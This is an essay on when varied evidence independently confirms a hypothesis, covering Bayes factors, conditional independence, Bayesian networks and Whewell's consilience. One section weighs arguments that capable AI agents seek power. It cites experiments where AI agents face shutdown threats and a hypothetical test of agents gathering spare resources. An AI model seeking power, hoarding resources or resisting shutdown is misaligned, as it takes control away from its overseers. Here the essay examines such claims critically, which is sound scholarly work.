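# When varied evidence counts as independent confirmation: consilience, Bayesian accounts and the case of power-seeking

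## What does it mean for evidence to add up?

Scientists, doctors and courts often have several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, and people generally trust the conclusion more when the pieces come from different sources. A jury, for example, gives more weight to two witnesses who have never met than to two who share a flat. Philosophers of science discuss this practice under names such as robustness, triangulation and the variety of evidence, and they ask when the added trust is justified. Several sources may agree because each has detected the same fact, or because they all depend on one origin, in which case counting them separately counts the same evidence several times. The difference matters for any argument from many kinds of evidence, including some arguments for the disputed claim that capable agents of every kind tend to seek power.

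Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of someone wondering whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Alex, a trustworthy friend but no meteorologist, thinks there will. Then Jessie, another friend, says the same, and the storm seems more likely still. But if both friends are only repeating the same radio forecast, counting both of them counts the forecast twice. If each heard the forecast but also had reasons of their own, Jessie's agreement should add some confidence, but less than if the two opinions were independent. Probability theory is much more useful than intuition for working out how much.

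In philosophy, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, even if the hypothesis remains unlikely. For example, a football club that wins one league match becomes more likely to win the championship, but may still be unlikely to do so. Hartmann and Sprenger (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, therefore distinguish evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from evidence that leaves it high.

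### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4, 50% makes 1 to 1, and 80% makes 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the clergyman Thomas Bayes (1701–1761), has its simplest form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given":

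likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

Evidence confirms a hypothesis if its likelihood ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however striking it looks.

Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of a friend who has bought a new car. About one new car in ten is a Ford, so the odds that he bought a Ford start at 1 to 9. He then turns up driving one. The chance of that is 80% if he owns a Ford and 5% if he does not, since he would then more probably have come by bus or in his wife's Toyota. The likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 9 and the probability to 64%. (Hartmann and Sprenger print 94%, which is the answer for someone who began at even odds.) If the observer had already been 95% sure because the friend had talked only about Fords, the same sighting would have raised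 the probability to just 99.7%. The likelihood ratio is 16 in both cases, which is why it can measure the evidence separately from anyone's prior beliefs.

The denominator, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, is harder to calculate than the numerator. It has to cover every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* there is almost never a way to calculate how probable the evidence would be under all of them. In practice, people compare a hypothesis with named rivals, which are other explanations that could account for the same evidence. If the list omits a good rival, the ratio comes out too high.

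### Two friends and one storm

We can work through the thunderstorm example with invented numbers. At this time of year, a storm follows 20% of evenings. Alex predicts a storm on 80% of the evenings before one, and wrongly predicts a storm on 20% of the evenings before a calm day. His prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 20%, which is 4. For someone who hears it, the odds of a storm rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, which means the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

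Jessie has the same record. If she makes up her own mind, her prediction multiplies the odds by 4 once more, and belief goes to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she simply repeats Alex, then after he has predicted a storm she is certain to predict one too, storm or no storm. Her likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50%. Counting evenings makes the same point without any formula. Of every 1,000 evenings, 200 come before a storm and 800 before a calm day:

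| What the listener hears | Evenings before a storm | Evenings before a calm day | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Alex predicts a storm | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Jessie agrees, having judged for herself | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Jessie agrees, having copied Alex | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Jessie agrees, and copies Alex half the time | 144 | 96 | 60% |

The independent Jessie is useful because she weeds out Alex's mistakes. She joins him in only 32 of his 160 false alarms, while the copying Jessie joins him in all of them. In the last row, Jessie thinks for herself half the time, but the figure is 60%, which is a good deal closer to 50% than to 80%.

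Independent evidence literally adds up on a logarithmic scale, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, odds of 1 to 4 are −2 and each independent report adds 2, so two reports bring the total to +2, which is odds of 4 to 1. In percentage points, the two reports add 30 each, but a third independent report of the same quality would add only 14. Hartmann and Sprenger list the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as one of several competing measures of support, alongside the plain difference in probability, and they suspect that the measures suit different questions. The logarithm is convenient for working out how several pieces of evidence combine.

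### Independence given the hypothesis, and given its negation

The multiplication in the example needed a condition. Once it is settled whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence must no longer change the probability of the other. This is conditional independence, and it has two halves:

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

P(E1 and E2 | not-H) = P(E1 | not-H) × P(E2 | not-H)

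Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that if two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both given the hypothesis and given its negation, their combined likelihood ratio is the product of their separate ratios. If each separate ratio is above 1, the product is larger than either, so every further piece of this kind must increase the confirmation.

The condition requires independence both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, because the likelihood ratio depends on the probability of the evidence in each case. Suppose that Alex and Jessie judge separately before a storm, as above, but that before a calm day only a mistaken radio bulletin can mislead them. The bulletin reaches both and wrongly forecasts a storm before one calm day in five. Both friends then predict a storm with probability 64% if a storm is coming (80% of 80%) and 20%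 if it is not. The joint likelihood ratio is 3.2, which raises the probability of a storm to 44%. One friend's prediction alone would have raised it to 50%. Jessie's agreement lowers the probability because it is certain when Alex wrongly predicts a storm and only 80% probable when he rightly predicts one.

Conditional independence is easily confused with plain independence, where one event makes no difference to the probability of another. Good witnesses to the same fact are not independent in the plain sense. Before anyone has spoken, the chance that Jessie will predict a storm is 32%. After Alex predicts one, it rises to 50%, even though the two have never discussed the weather. His prediction makes a storm more probable, and a storm makes her prediction more probable. Once we know whether a storm is coming, her chance of predicting one is 80% if it is and 20% if it is not, whatever Alex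 predicted. So a correlation between two sources does not prove that one copied the other. Any two sources that both track the truth and make their errors separately will agree more often than chance.

Plain independence is also too weak to guarantee that evidence adds up. Suppose someone throws a red and a blue four-sided die, and the hypothesis is that exactly one of them shows a 1. Its probability is 37.5%. Learning that the red die shows a 1 raises it to 75%, as would learning only that the blue die does. Learning both lowers it to zero. The dice are independent, yet two facts that each support the hypothesis together refute it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, make the corresponding point about a criminal trial. Two independent testimonies need not be more trustworthy than one, but if the crime itself accounts for the whole connection between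 them, two testimonies raise the probability of guilt more than one could.

### Diagrams of what depends on what

A Bayesian network is a diagram that uses arrows between variables to show which variables are probabilistically independent of each other. An arrow runs from one variable to another that directly depends on it, and no path of arrows may lead back to its start. The missing arrows matter most because they reduce the number of probabilities one has to assign. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million possible combinations, too many for anyone to assign a probability to each, but a diagram with few arrows requires only a small table of probabilities for each variable.

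Stegenga and Menon take a three-variable example from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. An infection, bacteria in the blood, is the common cause of internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the infection to each symptom, and no arrow joins the symptoms. Across all the patients in a hospital, the symptoms tend to occur together, so a doctor who finds bleeding has reason to look for inflammation. But among patients who have the infection, bleeding is no further guide to inflammation, and the same is true among patients who don't have it. The infection *screens off* the symptoms from each other, which means that once we know whether a patient has the infection, learning about one symptom doesn't change the probability of the other. The diagram is the same for the two friends who judge separately, with the coming storm in place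 of the infection and the friends in place of the symptoms.

Screening off has a longer history in the theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach used it to rule out spurious correlations. A falling barometer precedes storms but does not cause them, and Reichenbach's condition correctly rules it out as a cause because the drop in air pressure screens off the storm from the barometer.

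If both friends repeat the radio forecast, the diagram changes. An arrow runs from the storm to the forecast, and two arrows run from the forecast to Alex and to Jessie. The forecast now screens off both friends from the storm, so a listener who has heard it learns nothing more about the weather from either of them. Someone who hasn't heard it can learn the forecast from Alex, but then learns nothing more from Jessie.

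Arrows from two causes can also meet at a common effect. Pilditch and colleagues use the stock example of a lawn that may be wet because of rain or a sprinkler on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler each have an arrow to the lawn but no arrow between them, so they are independent until we learn that the lawn is wet. Finding that the sprinkler was running then makes rain less probable, because the sprinkler already explains the water. While learning the state of a common cause makes its effects independent, learning the state of a common effect makes its causes dependent. This happened with the two dice, which together determined whether the hypothesis was true, so assuming the hypothesis made them dependent.

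Drawing the arrows makes people state how sources depend on each other, which a correlation alone leaves open. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of two doctors who give a patient the same diagnosis. The doctors may have had similar training, they may have read the same test results, or one may have told the other what to think. All three would produce agreement, but they need different diagrams and can have different effects on what the patient should believe. In the experiments that Pilditch and colleagues cite, lay people often missed the redundancy when sources shared evidence and seemed to do better when sources shared a background. The method still depends on someone deciding correctly where the arrows go.

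### The variety-of-evidence thesis

The common view that varied evidence is better evidence is usually formulated as the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier target this claim in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In their models, "other things being equal" means that the hypothesis starts at the same probability in each case compared, and that each report taken singly would confirm it to the same degree. Without that proviso the thesis would be false, since two excellent measurements of one kind can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two poor ones of different kinds.

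Claveau and Grenier distinguish two senses of "varied". Reports can vary in reliability, meaning that whatever would make one wrong would not make the other wrong. Readings from two barometers by different makers are varied in this sense, unlike two readings from the same barometer. Reports can also vary in the aspect of the hypothesis they test, as a barometer reading and a satellite picture of the clouds do when the hypothesis is that a storm is coming. Evidence can be varied in one sense but not the other. Stegenga and Menon add that using different materials, instruments or theories, which they call ontic independence, does not by itself guarantee the conditional independence that the multiplication needs.

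Some philosophers have thought the thesis too obvious to need an argument. P. F. Strawson, whom Stegenga and Menon quote, held in 1952 that it was true by the meaning of the words. Others claimed to have proved it. Claveau and Grenier worked through a family of Bayesian networks and concluded that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

### The claim that capable agents seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, serve most final goals, so most capable agents will pursue them. The best-known statements of the idea are by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, collects the usual examples. An agent cannot fetch coffee if it has been destroyed, and it will stop working for its original goals if somebody rewrites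 them. Information, better reasoning and open options also help with nearly any goal. Tarsney groups many of these means under power, in the broad sense of being able to get what one aims at. He finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent. He also proves that without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give, in which case the claim predicts nothing about its choice.

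People who believe the claim can appeal to four bodies of evidence. Organisms compete for food and territory, and firms compete for capital and market share. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of mathematical models, keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning rewards. And AI agents can be put in situations where they could gain from seeking power, either to get more resources or because they are threatened with shutdown. This evidence looks independent because it comes from biology, economics, mathematics and computer experiments, but whether it is depends on what each body of evidence is evidence for.

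"Capable agents tend to seek power" can mean several things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, power among them, would raise the chance of reaching a final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to go after those things.
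- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to go after them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The philosopher Thorstad objects that Bostrom's definition moves from goal realization to goal pursuit as though one implied the other. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal realization concerns what would be useful for a single goal, whereas an agent has many goals and may not sacrifice all the others for one. The step to catastrophic pursuit is even larger. Most people want a salary, but few would rob for a fortune, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world, partly because most people do not find the prospect attractive.

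Thorstad holds that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs the catastrophic version, but the argument may not need a claim about "a wide range" of agents. Thorstad uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's formulation, in which the premise is only that some misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. A few such systems might be enough. But even that weaker premise is about how far agents will pursue power, and evidence that power is useful does not settle that.

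Evidence for one of the three claims may therefore do little to support another. This is easy to overlook because evidence can make a combined claim more probable by supporting only one part of it. Hartmann and Sprenger imagine a watch that gives strong evidence that a seminar is about to begin. The watch also confirms the claim that the seminar is about to begin *and* a certain football club will win the championship. If it raises the probability of the seminar from 20% to 80% while the club's chances stay at 1%, the probability of the combined claim quadruples from 0.2% to 0.8%, even though the watch provides no evidence about football. The claim of catastrophic goal pursuit likewise combines goal pursuit with a claim about how far agents would go. Evidence that agents pursue power at all may make the combined claim more probable by supporting the first part, without supporting the second.

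The same evidence can make it more likely that capable agents generally seek power and less likely that they seek it to a catastrophic degree. Suppose an observer gives 50% to the view that capable agents do not generally seek power, 40% to the view that they seek it within limits, and 10% to the view that they seek it to a catastrophic degree. A test then finds that AI agents gather spare resources but stop when an instruction forbids it. Suppose this result is 80% likely if agents seek power within limits, and 20% likely on each of the other two views. The probability that agents generally seek power, in either form, then rises from 50% to about 77%, while the probability that they seek it to a catastrophic degree falls from 10% to about 5%.

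## What did Whewell mean by a consilience of inductions?

The Victorian polymath William Whewell (1794–1866) held that if separate lines of reasoning, each starting from its own kind of facts, arrive at the same theory, then the theory must be true, not just probable. He called this convergence a *consilience of inductions*, meaning a "jumping together". He claimed to have drawn his philosophy of science from his earlier history of the sciences, so his case for consilience rests largely on past discoveries, especially Newton's theory of gravitation and the wave theory of light.

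### Facts and the ideas that connect them

Induction usually means generalising from examples, such as concluding that all swans are white from seeing only white ones. Whewell thought this left out the most important step, which is finding the idea that connects the facts. He called this step *colligation* in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), and one of his examples was Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Astronomers knew how long each planet took to go round the Sun and how its distance from the Sun compared with the Earth's. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as we are, and its year lasts 11.86 of ours. The two numbers look unrelated until someone thinks of cubing the first and squaring the second, which gives about 141 both times. Kepler found that the same match holds for the other planets.

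In *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858), part of the third edition of *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, Whewell compared facts to pearls that will not hang together until somebody provides a string. He used "induction" both for the act of connecting the facts and for the resulting general statement. Laura Snyder's *William Whewell*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the orbit of Mars as an example. Kepler used the idea of an ellipse to connect the positions of Mars that Tycho Brahe had recorded. He then generalised to the planet's unobserved positions, and later to the other planets.

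Whewell believed that the mind supplies the idea that connects the facts. His chief opponent, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, thought that Kepler's ellipse was in the facts all along, and that anyone who could have watched Mars trace its path would have recognised the shape. This disagreement affects how strongly consilience supports a theory. If investigators bring the connecting idea to the facts, two inductions may agree partly because the investigators brought the same idea to both.

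### Four tests of a hypothesis

Several ideas might connect the same facts, so Whewell needed a way to tell which was right. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, finds four tests in Whewell's work, each harder to pass than the one before.

The mildest is that a hypothesis must fit all the facts it was meant to explain. When Newton first suspected that gravity holds the Moon in its orbit, his idea required the Moon to fall sixteen feet in a minute from the straight line it would otherwise follow. (Whewell mistakenly writes "every second".) Newton calculated that it fell only thirteen. According to Whewell, he put the idea aside, although a man more attached to his own theories would have found an excuse for the discrepancy. The usual explanation is that Newton's figure for the size of the Earth was too small.

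A hypothesis must also predict new facts of the same kind. Whewell compared this to decoding a partly covered message. If a code that makes sense of the visible letters also gives the covered ones correctly, it is probably the right code. But some false theories pass this test. Ancient astronomers supposed that the planets moved on small circles, called epicycles, whose centres moved on larger ones. They used the theory to predict eclipses and tabulate the planets' positions, yet it misdescribed the layout of the heavens. Whewell concluded that predictions like these show that a hypothesis is largely true, but not that it is entirely true.

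Consilience is a more demanding test. A hypothesis passes if it explains, without adjustment, facts of a different kind from those its author had in mind. The author could hardly have shaped it to fit facts he wasn't thinking about.

The last test takes time to apply. Whewell thought that a true theory needs few new assumptions as people extend it, while a false one needs another for each new kind of fact. Chemists once explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. When they began weighing the substances that went into and came out of reactions, the theory worked only if phlogiston had negative weight, and some chemists accepted that. Whewell remarked that this test hardly differs from consilience, because a theory that explains a new kind of fact unaided needs no additions.

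### Gravitation

Newton's theory gives the clearest picture of inductions meeting. Suppose that a planet moves round the Sun in a circle, which is nearly true of most of them. Its path keeps bending towards the Sun, so it is always accelerating in that direction, and geometry gives the amount:

acceleration = 4π² × distance ÷ (time for one orbit)²

By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital time is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Its acceleration in a circular orbit is proportional to distance ÷ time², and therefore to 1 ÷ distance², so a planet twice as far away accelerates a quarter as much. Newton made a separate induction from the moons of Jupiter, as Snyder explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and found that they accelerate towards Jupiter by the same rule.

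Falling bodies fit the rule too. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so the Earth's pull there should be 3,600 (60 × 60) times weaker. A stone near the ground falls sixteen feet in its first second. The distance fallen grows with the square of the time, so a body falls 3,600 times as far in a minute as in a second. The two factors cancel, and the Moon should fall sixteen feet in a minute, as Newton's idea required.

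Whewell was most impressed that the theory also explained the precession of the equinoxes, which occurs because the Earth's axis slowly turns like that of a tilted spinning top, going round once in about 26,000 years. Newton had extended his force from the Sun and planets to all the heavenly bodies, partly to explain perturbations, which are small irregularities in the motions of the Moon and planets. He then showed that the Sun and Moon would cause precession by pulling on the bulge at the Earth's equator. Whewell drew a table of astronomy in which brackets join facts into laws and laws into wider laws. Precession has its own column until near the end, where it joins the column for the planets.

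But these two cases work differently. The planets, Jupiter's moons and falling bodies each give an induction of their own, and the results coincide. With precession, Newton applied the inverse-square force he already had to a new problem; nobody had separately inferred that force from precession. Whewell's formal definition describes two inductions that coincide, yet he called both kinds of case consilience. All the inductions relied on Newton's laws of motion, so a mistake in those laws would have affected them all.

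### The wave theory of light

Whewell's other great example was the contest between Newton's theory that light consists of particles and his nineteenth-century opponents' theory that it consists of waves. To explain the colours of thin films, such as soap bubbles, Newton supposed that the particles have alternating "fits" in which they pass easily through a surface or bounce easily off it. This worked for thin films but did not explain the fringes at the edges of shadows. The wave theorists explained the fringes by interference, in which waves strengthen or cancel each other, and found that interference also explained thin films better than the fits Newton had invented for them. Thomas Young also calculated the wavelength of light from each phenomenon, and the two results agreed closely. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Wayne Myrvold have since given formal accounts of why this kind of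 agreement is persuasive.

Crystals provided another case. A crystal of Iceland spar splits a ray of light in two, and Christiaan Huygens explained this by supposing that waves spread through it in the shape of a flattened or stretched sphere. Augustin Fresnel adjusted the idea until it gave the right directions for both rays. It then gave the right polarisation for each as well, meaning the direction in which the light vibrates, although nobody had designed it for that. Whewell's comparison of the two theories comes to roughly this:

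| What needed explaining | What the wave theory added | What the particle theory added |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of thin films | Nothing, since waves already have a length | "Fits" |
| Fringes at the edges of shadows | Nothing | Complicated attractions and repulsions |
| Polarisation | Vibrations that run across the ray | Particles with "sides" |
| Double refraction in crystals | Nothing | Special forces from the crystal's axes |

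Whewell may have been a little generous to the wave theory. He treated its sideways vibrations as hardly a new assumption, because the theory had not yet said which way light vibrates, but he counted the "sides" of the particle theory's particles as an addition. He also admitted that the wave theory seemed to need a new assumption to explain how light behaves in quartz. The contrast between the theories was still real, but it takes judgement to decide whether somebody has adjusted a theory or merely filled in a detail.

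### Does consilience prove a theory true?

Whewell held that consilience had "never yet been produced in favour of falsehood", and that it never could be. This makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio zero, because it gives a false theory no chance of explaining a second kind of fact that its author never considered. If he were right, a single consilience would make any theory certain, however unlikely it had seemed before.

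He gave two arguments for this. The first was that such an agreement is too great a coincidence for anyone to believe it came about by accident. The second was that the history of science contained no example of a false theory with consilience. Coko replies, as Larry Laudan and Menachem Fisch did before him, that no number of past cases could prove that a false theory will never have it. The theories in Whewell's two best examples have both turned out not to be strictly true. Einstein's theory of gravitation has replaced Newton's, and physicists have given up the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves.

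Coko suspects that Whewell's confidence came from his theology. Whewell believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had planted the beginnings of those ideas in human minds. The number of ideas that could connect the facts would be limited, and God would be unlikely to have made a world in which a wrong one fitted two unrelated sets of facts. Without that guarantee, another hypothesis might explain the same facts equally well, a possibility philosophers call the problem of underdetermination.

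Consilience can be strong evidence, but it is not proof. Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 100 and would certainly fit two kinds of fact if it were true. Suppose also that a false hypothesis shaped to fit the first kind has one chance in 1,000 of fitting the second. Fitting the second kind then raises the hypothesis's odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. But any rival that predicts the same facts gains just as much. Einstein's theory gives almost the same orbits, tides and precession as Newton's, so the agreement among these phenomena could not favour Newton's theory over Einstein's. It did favour both over theories without an inverse-square force or something very close to one.

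### Herschel, Mill, Jevons and Peirce

The astronomer John Herschel had made a similar point in 1830. He thought that the best confirmation of an induction comes from investigations very different from the one that produced it, especially when the confirmation is unexpected. He also warned that surprise can lead people to give a result more weight than it deserves.

Mill thought that Whewell had been misled in just this way. He argued that if a reading of an inscription makes sense of every visible letter, we should expect it to make sense of the few hidden ones too, even if it is wrong, because the writer may have given the inscription a double meaning. As Coko points out, Mill did not distinguish predicting more facts of the same kind from explaining facts of a different kind. His argument is much stronger against the first. A false reading of one inscription may well fit its hidden letters,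 but there is less reason to expect it to fit a separate inscription.

Mill had another objection that applies directly to consilience. Gravity, light and heat all weaken with the square of the distance from their source, yet nobody thinks that one mechanism produces all three. Likewise, he said, light may follow some of the laws of waves without there being an ether for the waves to travel through. Physicists eventually sided with Mill on this point, keeping the wave laws and dropping the ether. Mill did accept Newton's argument about the planets, because Newton had also shown that other kinds of force would not produce Kepler's laws. He thought we should believe a hypothesis when someone has ruled out its competitors.

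Whewell answered that he knew of no case in which two theories had explained a large and complicated body of facts equally well. Mill replied that, by Whewell's own account, the followers of Descartes, who thought that whirlpools of matter carried the planets round, kept modifying their theory until it matched Newton's results. Mill admitted that the whirlpools never explained precession, but said that neither side had been thinking about it. This reply is weak, because Whewell's test requires just such a fact.

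In *On the Philosophy of Discovery* (1860), his last book on the subject, Whewell offered a better comparison than the half-hidden message. Two people decode two different messages and, without consulting each other, arrive at the same key. Their agreement is like that of the two friends who judge the weather separately, but it does not rule out a different key that would have worked for both messages.

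William Stanley Jevons, an economist and logician, was more cautious than Whewell about certainty. He pointed out in 1874 that infinitely many formulas will fit any list of numbers, so agreement with known facts can never single out one law. He nevertheless held that a law's probability comes close to certainty when the law brings together many different facts, observed in very diverse circumstances. Coko criticizes Jevons for not explaining why this should be so or what makes facts different.

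The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an example of how a guess can turn into a theory. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gas consists of tiny particles in rapid motion, to explain the known relation between its pressure and volume. Peirce thought scientists had been right to neglect the idea, since it explained only the facts it was designed to explain. By 1878 it had support from several other kinds of facts and from the theory of heat, and Peirce considered it much more than a hypothesis. Probability fits this example better than Whewell's certainty does, because the idea was equally true in both years and only the evidence for it had changed.

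### Modern readings

The word "consilience" is now used more loosely. The biologist E. O. Wilson, for example, used it as the title of his 1998 book about the unity of knowledge across the sciences and humanities. According to Fisch, in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985), what later writers call consilience differs considerably from what Whewell meant. Philosophers also disagree about what he meant.

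Laudan (1981) observed in *William Whewell on the consilience of inductions* that most scholars had concentrated on Whewell's idealism, his emphasis on what the mind contributes to knowledge. Robert Butts argued in *Consilience of Inductions and the Problem of Conceptual Change in Science* (1977) that consilience can help us prefer one theory to a competitor but does not make a theory acceptable when there is nothing to compare it with. This fits Whewell's argument about light, where the wave theory looked so good largely because the particle theory did so badly, but not his claim that consilience establishes truth by itself.

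Butts also pointed out that a law sometimes has to change its meaning before it can be united with the others. Fisch adds that sometimes the explanatory theory has to be broadened instead. Newton's theory could illustrate both. Kepler's laws would hold exactly only if the planets did not pull on one another, so Newton had to treat them as approximations. And "gravity", which had meant the heaviness of things near the Earth, had to widen to cover the force that holds the planets in their orbits. If people alter the laws or the theory to make them fit together, the agreement is partly their own doing. Newton's alterations were testable, however, because his theory predicts the departures from Kepler's laws, which are called perturbations.

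Snyder reads consilience as a discovery about causes. On her reading, Newton found that planetary motion, the tides and falling bodies, which had seemed to be different kinds of event, are one kind because they share a cause. This partly answers Mill. Light and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, but sharing a form of law does not show that they share a cause. The Moon calculation was more specific, because it showed that the force on the Moon is as strong as the force on a falling stone would be at that distance, so there is no need to suppose a second force.

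### What consilience requires

Whewell never listed conditions for a consilience, but his definition and examples suggest several. Somebody should be able to reach the conclusion of each induction without knowing about the others. An astronomer who had never heard of Jupiter's moons could have found the inverse-square rule from the planets alone. Where a theory from one field explains facts in another, as with precession, there is only one induction to begin with. The evidence then depends on nobody having adjusted the theory to fit the new facts.

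The classes of facts must also differ, and Whewell gave no rule for deciding when they do. People used to explain pumps, siphons, and bellows that will not open when their holes are blocked by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. Whewell thought that a principle that explained such varied facts could not be altogether baseless. He was right, because air pressure causes them all, but the principle as people stated it was false. The fairer way to decide whether facts differ in kind is by how different they looked before anyone had the theory. Treating facts as one kind because they share a cause would protect Whewell's claim about consilience from this example, but it would also make the planets and the tides one kind, so gravitation would no longer be an example of consilience. By the fairer standard, the facts about the vacuum did differ in kind, and their consilience correctly indicated a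 common cause even though people were wrong about what it was.

Finally, the investigators must not have built the common conclusion into their descriptions of the facts. This is a serious worry on Whewell's account, because he thought every induction adds an idea that the facts do not contain. A biologist may describe an animal's territory as power, and an economist may describe a firm's market share the same way. Their agreement is a consilience only if each could have found facts that the description did not fit.

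## Why should new kinds of evidence confirm more than repeats?

Whewell thought a hypothesis gains more by explaining a new kind of fact than by predicting more facts of the old kind, but he did not explain why in terms of probability. Since the 1980s, Bayesian philosophers have given three main explanations. The correlation account is based on how surprising each new result is, and the eliminative account is based on which rival hypotheses the result makes improbable. Branden Fitelson's account is based on whether the result supports the hypothesis as strongly as it would on its own.

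We can test all three on a child who feels hot. The parent takes the child's temperature with an ear thermometer, which reads high. Most people would then check with a glass thermometer rather than use the ear thermometer again, and we can use invented numbers to calculate what they gain. Of every 1,000 children who feel hot, 100 have a fever, and both thermometers always read high for them. One in ten thermometers of either kind is faulty and reads high for everybody, and a fault in one is independent of a fault in the other. When a child has no fever, a working thermometer still reads high one time in nine, independently on each reading.

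### The correlation account

Allan Franklin and Colin Howson defended this account in 1984, as John Earman and the team of Howson and Peter Urbach did later. In its simplest form, it applies when the hypothesis entails the evidence, meaning that the evidence is certain if the hypothesis is true. P(E1...En | H) is then 1, and Bayes' rule reduces to:

P(H | E1...En) = P(H) / P(E1...En)

The denominator is the probability of getting all the results, and we can split it into one factor for each result:

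P(E1...En) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × ... × P(En | E1...En−1)

Each new result therefore divides the probability of the hypothesis by how probable that result was, given the earlier ones. A result that was 50% probable doubles the probability of the hypothesis, while one that was already certain leaves it where it was. For the hot child, the numbers come out like this:

| Readings so far, all high | Children with a fever | Children without | Probability of a fever | How probable the latest reading was |
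|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | |
| One ear reading | 100 | 180 | 36% | 28% |
| Two ear readings | 100 | 100 | 50% | 71% |
| Three ear readings | 100 | 91 | 52% | 96% |
| Nine ear readings | 100 | 90 | 53% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten ear readings | 100 | 90 | 53% | Over 99.9% |
| Nine ear readings and a glass one | 100 | 18 | 85% | 62% |

The second ear reading is useful because it filters out accidental high readings. By the ninth, nearly all the remaining false alarms come from faulty ear thermometers, and a tenth reading can't identify those because a faulty thermometer will read high again. The glass thermometer reads high for only a fifth of the remaining children without a fever, so it identifies most of the false alarms.

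The formula also limits what varied evidence can do. No probability can exceed 1, so P(E1...En) can never fall below P(H). If a hypothesis starts at 10% probability and correctly predicts three results that each had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, its probability rises to 80%. The next result it predicts must then already be at least 80% probable. In a long enough run of successes, each further success becomes nearly certain, and changing the kind of test can only postpone this.

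Howson and Urbach called two pieces of evidence similar if learning one makes the other more probable, and diverse if it makes little difference. Earman instead called a body of evidence diverse if the factors in the denominator rise slowly towards 1. Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, objected that Earman's factors depend on two things, how improbable each result was to begin with and how strongly the results are correlated. In November 1974, physicists at two accelerators independently discovered the same new particle, the J/psi. The two discoveries were highly correlated, but Wayne thought they were so unexpected that they supported the electroweak model, a theory of subatomic forces, more than many varied but less surprising results did. He therefore proposed measuring similarity separately:

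S = P(E2 | E1) / P(E2)

S is about 2.6 for two ear readings and about 1.7 for an ear reading and a glass reading. When the individual results are about equally probable beforehand, as they are here, the less correlated set confirms more strongly.

But S isn't 1 even for the two different thermometers, and it couldn't be for any pair this good. Each thermometer reads high for 28% of the children, so if the readings were independent in the plain sense, both would read high for about 78 children in 1,000. Both already read high for the 100 children with a fever. As with the two friends who judged the weather separately, some of the agreement comes from both being right. The parent wants to avoid agreement among the false alarms.

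### When the hypothesis does not entail the evidence

Few hypotheses entail their evidence. A real thermometer sometimes misses a fever, and then the simple formula no longer holds because the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis returns to the numerator:

P(H | E1...En) = P(H) × P(E1...En | H) / P(E1...En)

A surprising result does not confirm a hypothesis if it is just as improbable when the hypothesis is true. For example, a useless forehead strip might turn red for one child in five, whether or not the child has a fever. After nine high ear readings, a red strip is still 20% probable, so it is more surprising than a high reading on the glass thermometer. It is also uncorrelated with the other readings, so by Howson and Urbach's definition it is as diverse as evidence can be. Yet it does not change the probability of a fever, because the 20% appears in both the numerator and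 the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels.

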